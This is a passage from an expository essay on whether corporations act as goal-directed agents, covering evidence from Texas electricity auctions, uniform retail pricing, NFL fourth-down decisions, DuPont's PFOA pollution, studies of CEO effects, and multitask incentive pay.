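| Central Power and Light | 2,407 | 185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 2,380 | 140 | 6% |

Low scorers typically priced themselves out of the market. Guadalupe, for example, had a generator that could raise or lower its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. In one auction it offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and no reduction until the price fell to $11, so its output would have stayed the same at most of the likely prices.

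Nobody could have known the best offer exactly, because it depended on what rivals were about to bid. Hortaçsu and Puller therefore tested a crude rule, which was to bid as if rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier. Traders already had the figures to do this. The rule would have earned the average firm $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight. Every firm except Reliant did significantly worse than it would have under the rule.

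But bidding well costs money. A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading operation would need $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running costs alone are $114 an hour, averaged over the year. Denton could gain at most $31 an hour, so it sensibly paid little attention to the auction. Guadalupe was giving up about $2,240 in the hour studied. That was a busy time of day, and other hours may have offered less, but the cost of a trading desk is a weaker excuse for Guadalupe than for Denton.

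Firms with more at stake generally scored higher. Ownership mattered less than one might expect if firms optimised because their shareholders wanted profit. Once Hortaçsu and Puller allowed for size and technology, city-owned utilities scored slightly higher than investor-owned ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The scores cover a small part of each firm's business. Overall, the firms earned on average at most about 80% of their maximum profit. This figure assumes that they made the most of all their contracts, because Hortaçsu and Puller had no data on contract prices. Poor bidding was still expensive for the whole system. On the days with adequate data, producing the balancing power cost 27% more than necessary. About four-fifths of the excess came from firms that hardly took part, and the rest came from firms that were skilfully using their market power.

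### One price for every store

Retail chains have plenty of data on their customers and can change prices whenever they like. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used scanner records from 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general stores. They found that most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in some places were much more sensitive to price than in others.

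A small example shows why this can reduce profit. An item costs a chain $2. At a price of p dollars, its store in a rich suburb sells 100 − 10p of them a day, and its store in a poorer district sells 120 − 15p. The chain would do best to charge $6 in the suburb and $5 in the poorer district, for daily profits of $160 and $135, or $295 in total. If it must charge the same price in both, its best price is $5.40, which earns $289.

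The loss in this example is only 2%, but such losses add up across a chain's many products and stores. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million a year compared with their benchmark of optimal prices. People in the industry often attributed this to managerial inertia and a fear that customers would resent different prices. Differences in average prices between chains, though, were broadly what the benchmark predicted. The chains seemed to set their general level of prices well but adjust it poorly to each neighbourhood.

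Uniform prices may not be a mistake. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets. The study found that a large chain can earn more with a national price than with local prices, depending on the competition it faces. One possible reason is that cutting a price to match a local rival encourages the rival to cut again, while a chain that won't vary its prices by location gives rivals less reason to start a price war. The example of the two stores leaves this out because it assumes that no competitor would react.

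Recent evidence also makes it harder to attribute uniform pricing to a single company-wide habit. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, find that uniform pricing varies from product to product within categories of food. Chains may have good reasons to treat some products differently, or the people responsible for those products may have different habits. To tell which, we would need to know whether chains set local prices more often for products where doing so would increase profit more.

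### Fourth down

Professional sport offers a cleaner test, because a team has little to gain from a decision during a game except a better chance of winning. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it has not succeeded after three, it usually kicks, either far down the field so that its opponents start from a worse position, or at the goal for three points. It can instead try for the remaining yards, but if it falls short, its opponents take over where the play ended.

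Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, examined the choice between kicking and going for it on fourth down, using play-by-play records of 732 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000. He focused on the first quarter, when teams don't need to worry much about the score or the clock. For each position on the field, he estimated how many more points than its opponent an average team could expect to score. He then valued each option as the points it scored immediately plus the value of the position it led to. Because teams seldom go for it on fourth down, he used the results of third-down plays to estimate what would happen if they did.

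Suppose a team on fourth down is two yards from its opponents' goal line. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Trying to carry the ball over the line has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven, so it also averages three. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start next to their own goal line, while they usually start from a better position after a successful kick. Romer calculated that trying to carry the ball over would raise the team's chance of winning by about three percentage points. The teams in his sample faced this situation nine times in the first quarter and kicked every time.

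Over the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, they went for it only 9 times. He estimated that better decisions throughout the game would bring a team about one extra win every three seasons.

Coaches know things that averages leave out, such as the weather and who is injured. This can justify some of the kicks, but hardly so many. In their own half of the field, teams went for it on fourth down on only 7 of the 512 occasions when Romer's analysis favoured it. If coaches had been picking out rare opportunities, their attempts should have turned out unusually well. But in a larger sample of 1,338 attempts, the results were about what one would predict from third-down plays.

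These organisations had strong reasons to get the decision right. Coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and anyone could study what other teams had done. *What was lost?*, a study written at least a decade after Romer's findings, reports no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response, even though *The New York Times* had by then built a tool that published the recommended choice during games.

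The coach's interests may explain the kicks better than the team's do. People blame a coach when an unusual decision fails, but say little about a conventional kick. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* used historical data on college football to predict which coaches were likely to lose their jobs, and found that those coaches went for it on fourth down less often. A coach could therefore be choosing sensibly for himself while his team fails to maximise its chance of winning.

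### What the Indian mills did not know

A firm can also fail to optimise because nobody in it knows a better way to run it. *Does management matter?* (Bloom 2011) reports an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and four other economists that tested this in 20 Indian textile firms of about 300 employees each. The firms received a diagnosis of their management, and plants chosen at random then got four months of free advice from a large international consultancy. The other plants show what would have happened without the advice.

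The paper *Does Management Matter?* reports that adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Quality and efficiency improved, and plants held less stock. Within three years, the firms that had received the advice were opening more plants.

*Does Management Matter?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the firms had often not adopted these practices earlier because they had not heard of them or did not see how they could help. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, which fits the earlier calculation of how slowly selection works among profitable firms.

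Varian's test would not have revealed the problem, because it compares a firm only with its own past choices and none of these firms had tried the better methods. The experiment also helps to separate capability from goals. Firms uninterested in profit would have had little reason to use the advice or to expand afterwards, so these firms' response suggests that they were already trying to make money but did not know how to make more. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the football teams, which kept kicking even though the better choice was public knowledge.

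### A profitable decision to pollute

The chemical company DuPont appears to have optimised so well that it did harm. For decades it used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) draws on thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. By 1984 people in the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year they found it in the drinking water of nearby communities.

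The heads of nine business units met with legal and scientific staff in May 1984 to decide what to do about PFOA. They could stop using it, keep using it but burn the waste, or continue as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. The company continued as before and more than doubled its production of PFOA.

Shapira and Zingales estimated the value of each option in 1984 dollars. Using PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion in future profits. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total. The harm to health was at least $369 million, even though they counted only six diseases among 70,000 people living near the plant. Burning the waste was therefore by far the best choice for society.

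For shareholders, the harm mattered only if the company would have to pay for it. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion, but most of this came decades later. At the interest rate of 9.8% that Shapira and Zingales used, the settlement of about $670 million that it reached in 2017 was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million. If π is the probability that the company would have to pay, an incinerator made financial sense only if

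π × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means that π had to exceed about 19%.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the risk was so high. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, so companies had evidently found it easy to keep quiet. DuPont was found out through a series of unlikely events, including that a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farmer's case against one.

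The 19% figure assumes that the executives foresaw both what DuPont would pay and when. If they had expected the same penalties after ten years, those penalties would have been worth about $450 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at a probability of only about 4%. Any expected damage to the company's reputation would also lower the threshold.

The documents also don't show anyone at DuPont doing this calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, Shapira and Zingales (2017) wrote that the documents suggested a "rational decision". The more cautious 2026 version finds no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone, and notes that the memo on the meeting left out important findings and recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard. The memo did include the cost of the incinerator and the profits at risk, so the executives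 were comparing plans by their effect on the business. We don't know whether they weighed the chance of getting caught or just preferred not to disturb a profitable product.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, proposed in the 1950s that people and organisations often settle for an acceptable option rather than look for the best one. They set a minimum level of performance, examine options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. If none does, they search harder and eventually lower their standards, and they raise them when they succeed easily. He called this satisficing. Cyert and March drew on his work in their account of firms as coalitions.

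In the pricing example, a manager who had to earn $280 a day from the two stores would try $5.40, see that it brought in $289, and turn to something else without discovering that the stores could earn another $6. The Indian mills also fit this description if their owners were satisfied with the earnings and so had no reason to look for new methods.

But a careful optimiser might also stop searching early, because search takes time and money. It will search harder whenever there is more to gain, even if profits are already comfortable, whereas a satisficer will do so only when results fall below its target. The link between stakes and performance in Texas therefore fits this kind of optimiser better than a satisficer. Guadalupe and Central Power and Light are exceptions, because they had slightly more to gain than Calpine and captured far less of it.

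The evidence from football is also mixed. Romer separately examined later parts of games in which teams were losing but could still recover. These teams went for it on about 19% of their fourth downs, compared with about 4% in the first quarter, as we would expect from satisficers who abandon their habits when results are poor. But teams that wanted to win would also take more risks when behind, and these teams were still too cautious. They went for it 596 times, but should have done so 1,147 times even by the first-quarter analysis.

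The claim that firms satisfice has the same weakness as the claim that everything maximises something. If we choose the acceptable level after seeing what a firm did, almost any conduct will fit. The claim is informative when we know the target beforehand, for instance from a budget or a loan agreement, and can check whether the firm starts looking for alternatives when it misses that target.

### How close firms come

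Hortaçsu and Puller's score resembles Everitt and others' measure of goal-directedness in language models, because it compares what each company earned with what its own power stations could have earned. But a firm that doesn't care about the auction and one that doesn't know how to bid get the same low score. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues went further and estimated how sophisticated each Texas firm's reasoning about its rivals was, using a model in which some bidders think more steps ahead than others. Separating skill from motive completely would require varying one while holding the other fixed, much as the Indian experiment did by supplying knowledge.

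Practice also brings firms closer to the optimum, though slowly. Hortaçsu and Puller found that scores in Texas rose by about three percentage points every hundred days. The six best bidders improved at about the same estimated rate as the rest, though their rise could have been due to chance. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite evidence that bids in a British electricity market, three to four years after deregulation, fitted a model in which every firm responds as well as it can to the others. They warn that such models do not apply to some auctions held rarely or soon after a large shock, when bidders have had little chance to learn what to expect.

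Reliant came close to the optimum in a decision that it made every day, with a great deal of money at stake and results that were soon visible. Few of a corporation's most important decisions are like that. It may merge with a rival or abandon a product only once in a generation, and by the time anyone can tell whether the choice was right, conditions have changed and the firm has no comparable case to learn from. In such decisions we should expect a firm to take large, obvious opportunities for profit and to miss many others. That is enough for goal-directedness in the behavioural sense, but it falls far short of maximising expected utility. The football teams show that even frequent decisions with clear results can go wrong for years when whoever makes them would be blamed for trying something better.

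## Do a corporation's objectives survive a change of officers?

A new chief executive can change how well a company performs without changing what it is trying to do, just as a football team that replaces its coach may win more games or fewer but still tries to win. A company's objective can also change while its performance stays the same. If a brewery has been spending a tenth of its revenue on improving its beer, and its new chief executive spends that money on a racing team instead, the brewery has a different objective but may report the same profit.

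Most research on chief executives measures their effect on performance, because profits are easy to find in company accounts. This research is only indirect evidence about objectives, though people cite it to show that companies do or don't outlast their leaders.

### Dividing up the variation in profit

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor set the pattern for this research in *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972). Their method, variance decomposition, measures how much profits vary across many companies and years, and estimates how much of that variation is associated with the calendar year, the industry, the company and the chief executive.

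Suppose a company's profit margin was 8%, 7% and 9% under one chief executive, then 4%, 3% and 5% under the next. The six-year average is 6%, and the squared differences from it add up to 28. If the margin had been 8% every year under the first chief executive and 4% every year under the second, the sum would have been 24. The change of chief executive therefore accounts for 24/28, or 86%, of the variation. In a large sample, researchers usually remove the variation they can attribute to the year, the industry and the company before they attribute any to chief executives.

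Lieberson and O'Connor studied 167 large American corporations over twenty years. Chief executives accounted for about 15% of the variation in profit margins and less than half that share of the variation in sales. Industry and company accounted for far more. Many readers concluded that leaders matter little. Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors had consistently shown the opposite, and supported this with results from large British retailers.

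Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, extended the method to 1,015 American firms and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. They also corrected a weakness in the original study, which had counted either a new president or a new chairman as a change of leader, although only one of them was really in charge. The table shows how they divided the variation in return on sales (profit as a share of revenue).

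| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The chief executive's share of the variation in company performance quadrupled, while the industry's share fell almost to zero. Two other measures of performance showed the same rise in the chief executive's share, as did a different statistical method that accounts for chief executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries. That method attributed 26.4% of the variation in return on sales to the chief executive in the last period.

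Even then, lasting differences between companies accounted for twice as much of the variation in the table as chief executives did. These differences don't show that a corporation has an objective of its own that persists whoever runs it, because they can have other causes. A company with a cheap source of copper, for example, will make more money than its rivals under one chief executive after another.

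The share of variation attributed to chief executives also depends on the order in which researchers consider the factors. In Quigley and Graffin (2017), *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, chief executives account for about 18% of the variation in return on assets when they are considered last and 52.8% when they are considered first. The estimates differ because some of the variation could belong to either the company or its chief executives. If a company has always appointed cautious people, for example, we can't tell from these figures whether the caution is the company's or theirs.

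Other top managers seem to affect a company's performance less than the chief executive does. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019) compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 of their senior colleagues and found that the colleagues' effects were important but smaller. Quigley and Hambrick cite earlier work that found chief executives had a far greater effect in American firms than in Japanese ones, and attributed this partly to how much freedom each culture gives individuals.

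### How much is luck

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that the method credits chief executives with luck. Suppose that 100 chief executives serve for five years each, and that every year's profit is drawn at random from the same range, so that none of them makes any difference. Five random draws rarely average out exactly, so some of the 100 will look gifted and others hopeless. On average, the differences between them will account for

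99/499 ≈ 20%

of the variation. (The figures are 99 and 499, one less than the numbers of chief executives and of results, because the overall average is itself calculated from the same results.) If each served for ten years, there would be 1,000 results and the share would fall to 99/999, or about 10%, because luck has more time to even out.

Markus Fitza used data from real companies to test how much of the measured effect of chief executives on profits could be due to chance. As Quigley and Graffin recount, he first measured an effect of 17.7%. He then replaced the profits with random numbers, kept everything else the same, and still got 13.3%. After allowing for the margin of error, he concluded that only about 4 percentage points of the original effect could be distinguished from chance.

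Quigley and Graffin replied that a standard correction already deals with this problem. Statisticians call the share of variation that a model explains R², and adjusted R² reduces it according to how many separate averages the model has to estimate. For the 100 chief executives, the formula is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × 499/400.

If R² is 99/499, as we expect from pure noise, the corrected value is zero. If the chief executives had accounted for 35% of the variation, the corrected value would be about 19%. When Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test, the correction reduced the chief executives' effect from 18% to 13% in the real data and from 11% to zero in the random data.

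Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017) that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects firms, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, even with the more advanced methods. The assumptions matter because the correction for luck treats each year's luck as independent, when luck often lasts for several years. If a rival withdraws its best-selling drug, a company may have five good years that look like the achievement of whoever was in charge.

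The size of the effect is therefore still disputed. Even if it were settled, we wouldn't know whether a corporation's objectives survive a change of officers, because these measurements, like the scores of the Texas electricity firms, don't separate skill from motive.

### Managers who move between firms

Choices about borrowing, dividends and takeovers are better evidence of what a firm is trying to do. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) asked whether managers take such policies with them when they change firms. They quote John Reed of Citicorp, who called himself a builder and his counterpart Sandy Weill an acquirer. To see whether such differences are general, they followed about 500 top managers who had worked at two or more large American firms, for at least three years at each.

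"Managing with Style" first estimates the dividends each firm would normally pay, given its history, its earnings and the year. It then tests whether managers who paid out more than expected at one firm did the same at another. Including managers' identities in the model raised the share of variation it explained (adjusted R²) from 65% to 72% for dividends and from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions. Managers who bought more companies also tended to spend less on equipment and research.

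These results suggest that managers determine a firm's policies, but Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect, because firms don't choose their executives at random. A manager may impose her own style on a firm whose board is too weak to stop her. However, each board may instead have chosen a manager to suit a strategy it already had, and following managers between firms doesn't rule this out.

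Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, later tried to replicate the study and mostly found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, the imaginary careers explained firms' policies about as well as the real ones. This suggests that much of the apparent style is a statistical artefact, like the talent of Fitza's imaginary chief executives.

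But the random test can also mislead. In *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, Carow (2024) simulated firms in which individual managers did affect policy. When few managers moved between firms, shuffling their careers left the explanatory power largely unchanged, so a researcher could have wrongly dismissed a real effect. Carow recommends checking how the test behaves on simulated data structured like the real data before drawing conclusions. Bertrand and Schoar's figures are therefore weak evidence that officers bring their own policies with them, and the failed replication is not strong evidence against this.

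### Changes that the firm did not choose

Deaths and serious illnesses remove a chief executive whether or not the board wanted a change, so they help researchers separate the new chief executive's influence from the board's decision.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared officers' departures that firms had chosen with those they had not. Firms' policies varied no more than usual after departures they had not chosen, but changed by abnormally large amounts after those they had. These changes were larger when the firm could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. The working paper, which Small (2011) presented on a Harvard Law School forum as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007. It found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after deaths, health problems and, in some tests,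 ordinary retirements.

This is the best evidence in the literature that a corporation's policies can outlast its officers, and it suggests how. A board that was satisfied with the chief executive it lost can look for a similar one, while a board that wants change can look for someone who will bring it. This would explain why policies change more after chosen departures, especially where there were many candidates. The policies survive a change of chief executive, but they might not survive if the directors change their minds or if the people who elect the directors replace them.

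The result has limits. Companies adjust their borrowing and investment all the time, so a new chief executive could make different changes that are no larger than her predecessor's would have been. A company's purpose can also change without affecting its financial totals. For example, a drug company that moved its entire research budget from malaria to baldness would still spend the same amount on research.

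Studies of illness and death find clearer effects on performance. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses hospital stays to compare the same firm under the same chief executive when she is present and when she is absent. In data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, it finds that these absences significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and firms with younger chief executives. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect on performance.

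When a chief executive spends two weeks in hospital, her aims for the company presumably stay the same, and so do its owners' aims. The Danish results therefore show that a company's profits and even its investment can change without a change in anyone's aims. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a new objective from a change in the accounts.

In a 2010 draft, Bennedsen and colleagues found that firms' performance declined when a chief executive or one of their close relatives died, but not when a board member did. Boards can still preserve a company's policies if this is true, because their main influence is on the choice of the next chief executive. That choice may be years away, and the remaining directors can make it without the one who died.

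Investors believe that individual chief executives matter. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), a working paper revised in May 2026, examines how firms' value, performance and behaviour changed when chief executives died. An earlier draft covered 458 deaths in publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 2012, of which 162 were sudden. Many deaths caused share prices to rise or fall sharply. These movements predicted changes in the firms' operating performance, so shareholders seem to have known which chief executives were helping.

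The rises in value count against the claim that a corporation removes officers who don't serve its pursuit of profit. If boards did this reliably, shareholders would seldom gain from a chief executive's death. Yet many of these chief executives were still in office when they died, and the deaths of older ones tended to increase the firm's value. Some had probably been pursuing aims of their own, but others may have wanted profit and been badly suited to the job or overpaid.

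Jenter and colleagues' finding is hard to reconcile with the working paper in which Fee and colleagues found no abnormal changes in profitability. Share prices may be the more sensitive measure, since they respond at once to what investors expect over many years, while annual profits fluctuate for many other reasons. The deaths of good and bad chief executives also have opposite effects, which can cancel out in an average.

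### Who gets the money

A firm's treatment of its workers can reveal a change of objective that its profits and investment would not. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire, compares managers with and without business degrees, using data from the United States and Denmark. Within five years after a manager with a business degree was appointed, wages fell 6% in the American firms and 3% in the Danish ones, relative to other firms. Sales, investment and employment did not grow any faster.

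Acemoglu and his colleagues also looked at what happened when demand for a firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control. Only managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with their workers. Managers with business degrees were just as good at taking advantage of the new demand, so the difference seems to lie in whose interests they served. To check that appointing managers with business degrees caused the fall in wages, the researchers used cases where the previous manager had retired or died.

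This is some of the most direct evidence that a change of officers can change what a firm pursues. But a manager who stops sharing profits with workers may be doing what shareholders want, so the evidence doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the officers' goals simply replace the corporation's. If so, the earlier managers had used their freedom to pursue something else, and the new ones brought the firm closer to the goal that Stross and others ascribe to corporations. Either way, the objective implied by the firm's behaviour changed with the person in charge.

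### Founders and their successors

In a founder-run firm, the founder is often the chief executive, the main shareholder and the only director with real influence. When she dies, nobody with the same authority remains to appoint a successor who shares her aims.

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied more than 500 such deaths at young Norwegian firms in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), comparing each firm with similar ones whose founders had survived. A founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%, and made the firm less likely to survive. The losses persisted over the following years, whereas they would have faded if the death had only disrupted the firm until it found a replacement.

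These effects are far larger than those found in big public companies, and they support Kuipers's view that a tiny corporation can't be distinguished from its founder. But they are effects on performance, not necessarily on objectives. The founder may have been the only person with the firm's customer relationships and technical knowledge, so her successors could share her objective and be unable to achieve it.

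*Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg, 2009) examines 50 venture-backed companies, using each company's early business plan, the documents from its initial public offering, and a later annual report. The jockey in the title is the management team and the horse is the business. Almost all the companies were still in the same line of business at the time of the annual report, although fewer than half still had the chief executive named in the business plan and turnover among other senior managers was also high.

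Officer turnover was higher in companies that had built up more assets that didn't depend on particular people, such as patents and equipment. This may explain why the Norwegian firms fared so badly. A company that owns a patent on a heart valve can hire someone else to sell the valve. A consultancy whose clients all came for the founder's advice has little to pass on to a successor.

However, the study included only companies that survived long enough to go public. A start-up that collapsed when its founder left, or that abandoned its original idea and then failed, would not appear in the sample. Kaplan and his colleagues found similar results for all the companies that went public in the United States in 2004, which shows that the pattern isn't limited to companies backed by venture capital, but that sample also excludes companies that failed before going public.

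A line of business is also only part of an objective. A chief executive could sell heart valves to save as many patients as possible, and a successor could sell them to make as much money as possible, but the study would show no change. In Stross's terms, the evidence is about the overt goal, not the pursuit of money.

Venture capitalists were also a new controlling influence in these companies. They usually take seats on the board and have a large say in who runs the company, so the people who chose successors to the founder's managers had often backed the original plan. The business may have stayed the same because its investors still believed in it.

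In large companies whose shares are widely held, continuity comes instead from the overlap between directors' terms. Suppose a board has nine directors and replaces one each year. Whenever it appoints a chief executive, most of its members will have served with the previous one, and some will have helped choose that predecessor. After nine years all the original directors have left, but a new group never took over all at once. This overlap protects an objective from sudden change, though each new director may interpret the objective a little differently, and the differences can add up over several decades.

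A new controlling shareholder can change a corporation's objectives. Berkshire Hathaway was a struggling textile manufacturer when the investor Warren Buffett took control of it in 1965. He used its cash to buy insurance companies and other businesses, and closed its last textile mills in 1985. The corporation kept its name and became one of the most valuable in the world. Describing it in 1960 as an agent whose goal was to make cloth would have led to wrong predictions about almost everything it did later. The corporation continued to pursue profit, but Buffett wanted that too.

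### How long companies last

A corporation's objective can outlast its officers only if the corporation does. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined data from 1950 to 2009 on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies. They found that about half of any group of companies disappeared within roughly a decade, in every sector of the economy. A company's chance of disappearing hardly varied with its age, so one that had been public for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been public for five.

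If exactly half of public companies disappear every ten years, a quarter remain after twenty years and about 3% after fifty, and the average company lasts about fourteen years. In Quigley and Hambrick's most recent period, chief executives appear in the data for an average of a little over five years. This understates their full terms, because some began before the period or ended after it. A typical public company therefore outlasts one or two chief executives, and only a small minority outlast ten.

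Stross gives large American corporations a typical lifespan today of less than a quarter of a century. Commentators often base figures of this kind on how long companies stay in a share index such as the S&P 500, which lists about 500 large American companies. But a company can leave an index because it has shrunk or because others have outgrown it, and carry on trading for decades. Daepp and colleagues used a better measure, whether a company still reported its sales, and their study appears to support Stross. However, their measure also counts some surviving companies as dead, because a company stops reporting separately when another buys it, and may stop when private investors buy all its shares. The study also measures a company's lifespan only from when the company enters the public records, by which time it may already be old.

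Public companies disappear most often through acquisition, but an acquired company's objective can survive. If a large brewer buys a small one, the same people may go on making the same beer in the same building. The small brewer may even remain a legal person, as a subsidiary. But its directors now answer to a single shareholder that can quickly replace them all, so its objective will last only as long as the large brewer allows.

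The steady death rate means that old public companies are as likely to disappear as young ones. If companies became better at surviving with experience, or if competition gradually weeded out the ones that were bad at it, the older ones should disappear less often. Luck alone produces that pattern among Borel's coin-tossers, where the pairs that have played longest are the least likely to stop in the next minute. However, the figures combine bankruptcies with takeovers, which shareholders often welcome because they are paid well. A board can therefore serve its owners' objective by selling the company at a good price, even though the sale ends the corporation.

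## Do pay and targets decide what a corporation pursues?

A company's pay scheme usually stays in force when its chief executive leaves. The sales staff still earn commission on the same products, and the division heads still have to reach this year's profit figure. A corporation could therefore keep pursuing the same thing under different officers because it keeps paying people to pursue it. But a company can pay only for what it can measure, so it often rewards a proxy for what it wants.

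### Paying for one task and needing two

Economists treat pay as a principal–agent problem. The principal, who pays for the work, sees only a measure of output, x, which depends partly on luck. In a linear contract she pays the agent

w = αx + β,

where β is a fixed sum and α is the rate for each unit of measured output.

In a simple version, the agent's effort t is worth t to the principal and costs him t²/2 in tiredness and lost leisure. Another unit of effort earns him α and costs him t, so he works until t equals α. A higher rate makes him work harder, but it also makes his income depend more on luck, and he wants extra pay for bearing that risk. If r measures how much he dislikes risk and σ² how much luck varies, the rate that leaves the two of them best off together is

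α = 1/(1 + rσ²).

If luck plays no part, α is 1 and the agent keeps the full value of his extra work. If rσ² is 3, he keeps a quarter of it. Because he has only one task, α affects how hard he works but not what he works on.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who has several tasks. Their example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

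The same thing can happen in a bank. Suppose a seller divides ten hours between opening accounts and finding out what customers need. She opens two accounts per hour of selling, but they are useful only if they suit the customers, so we can value her work at $10 times the hours she spends selling times the hours she spends on customers' needs. The bank can count the accounts but can't measure the benefit to customers.

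| | Hours selling | Hours on customers' needs | Accounts opened | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 10 | $250 |
| Commission of $5 an account | 10 | 0 | 20 | $0 |

On a fixed wage, the employee doesn't mind how she spends the ten hours, so she splits them equally, as the bank asks. With the commission, each hour she moves to selling earns her another $10, so she moves them all. The bank records twice as many accounts, all worthless. A commission of one cent would have the same effect, because the other task earns her no commission.

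Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is the best linear contract when a job has no value unless the worker does a task that nobody can measure. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that workers will do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay and don't care which task they do. A seller who enjoys helping customers does care, and could keep helping them despite a small sales commission, though perhaps not a large one.

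The theory may explain why firms often avoid strong incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee gains if the restaurant is worth more in ten years, so he has a reason to look after it. A salaried manager who earned a large commission on sales would have a reason to neglect the restaurant.

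### How closely officers' pay follows the share price

The usual measure for chief executives is the value of the company's shares. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The estimate included pay, shares and options, and the risk of dismissal. At that rate, a chief executive who bought an unnecessary $1 million jet would bear $3,250 of the cost, while the owner in the earlier example, who had sold 40% of her firm, bore $600,000.

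A small share of a large company's gains can still be a lot of money. A strategy that added $1 billion to the company's value would bring the same chief executive $3.25 million. Stock options later strengthened the link between pay and company value. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman found in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (1998) that the median chief executive of a large American company made about $1 million in a year when its shares lost 7%, and about $5 million in a year when they gained 20%. Such pay gives an officer a strong reason to care about large changes in the share price but little reason to avoid small amounts of waste.

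### Giving up value to reach a number

Officers can also raise the share price, at least for a while, by meeting investors' earnings expectations. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and found that 78% would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, adds that 55% of them would delay starting a project to avoid missing an earnings target. The executives preferred such measures to legal accounting adjustments, possibly because the fraud at the energy company Enron had given those adjustments a bad name.

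The two benchmarks that mattered most were earnings in the same quarter a year earlier and stock-market analysts' consensus forecast. Companies often guide analysts' forecasts but don't control them. A company may therefore sacrifice value to reach a number that neither its board nor its officers chose.

Most of the executives thought that delaying a good project did less harm than missing an earnings target. In their view, investors assume that a healthy company can find one more cent of earnings per share when it needs to. If a company falls a cent short, investors suspect hidden trouble and its shares drop sharply. If that is right, an officer who delays a good project may be protecting shareholders from other investors' overreaction. She is also protecting her own career and reputation, which the executives said mattered more to them than bonuses.

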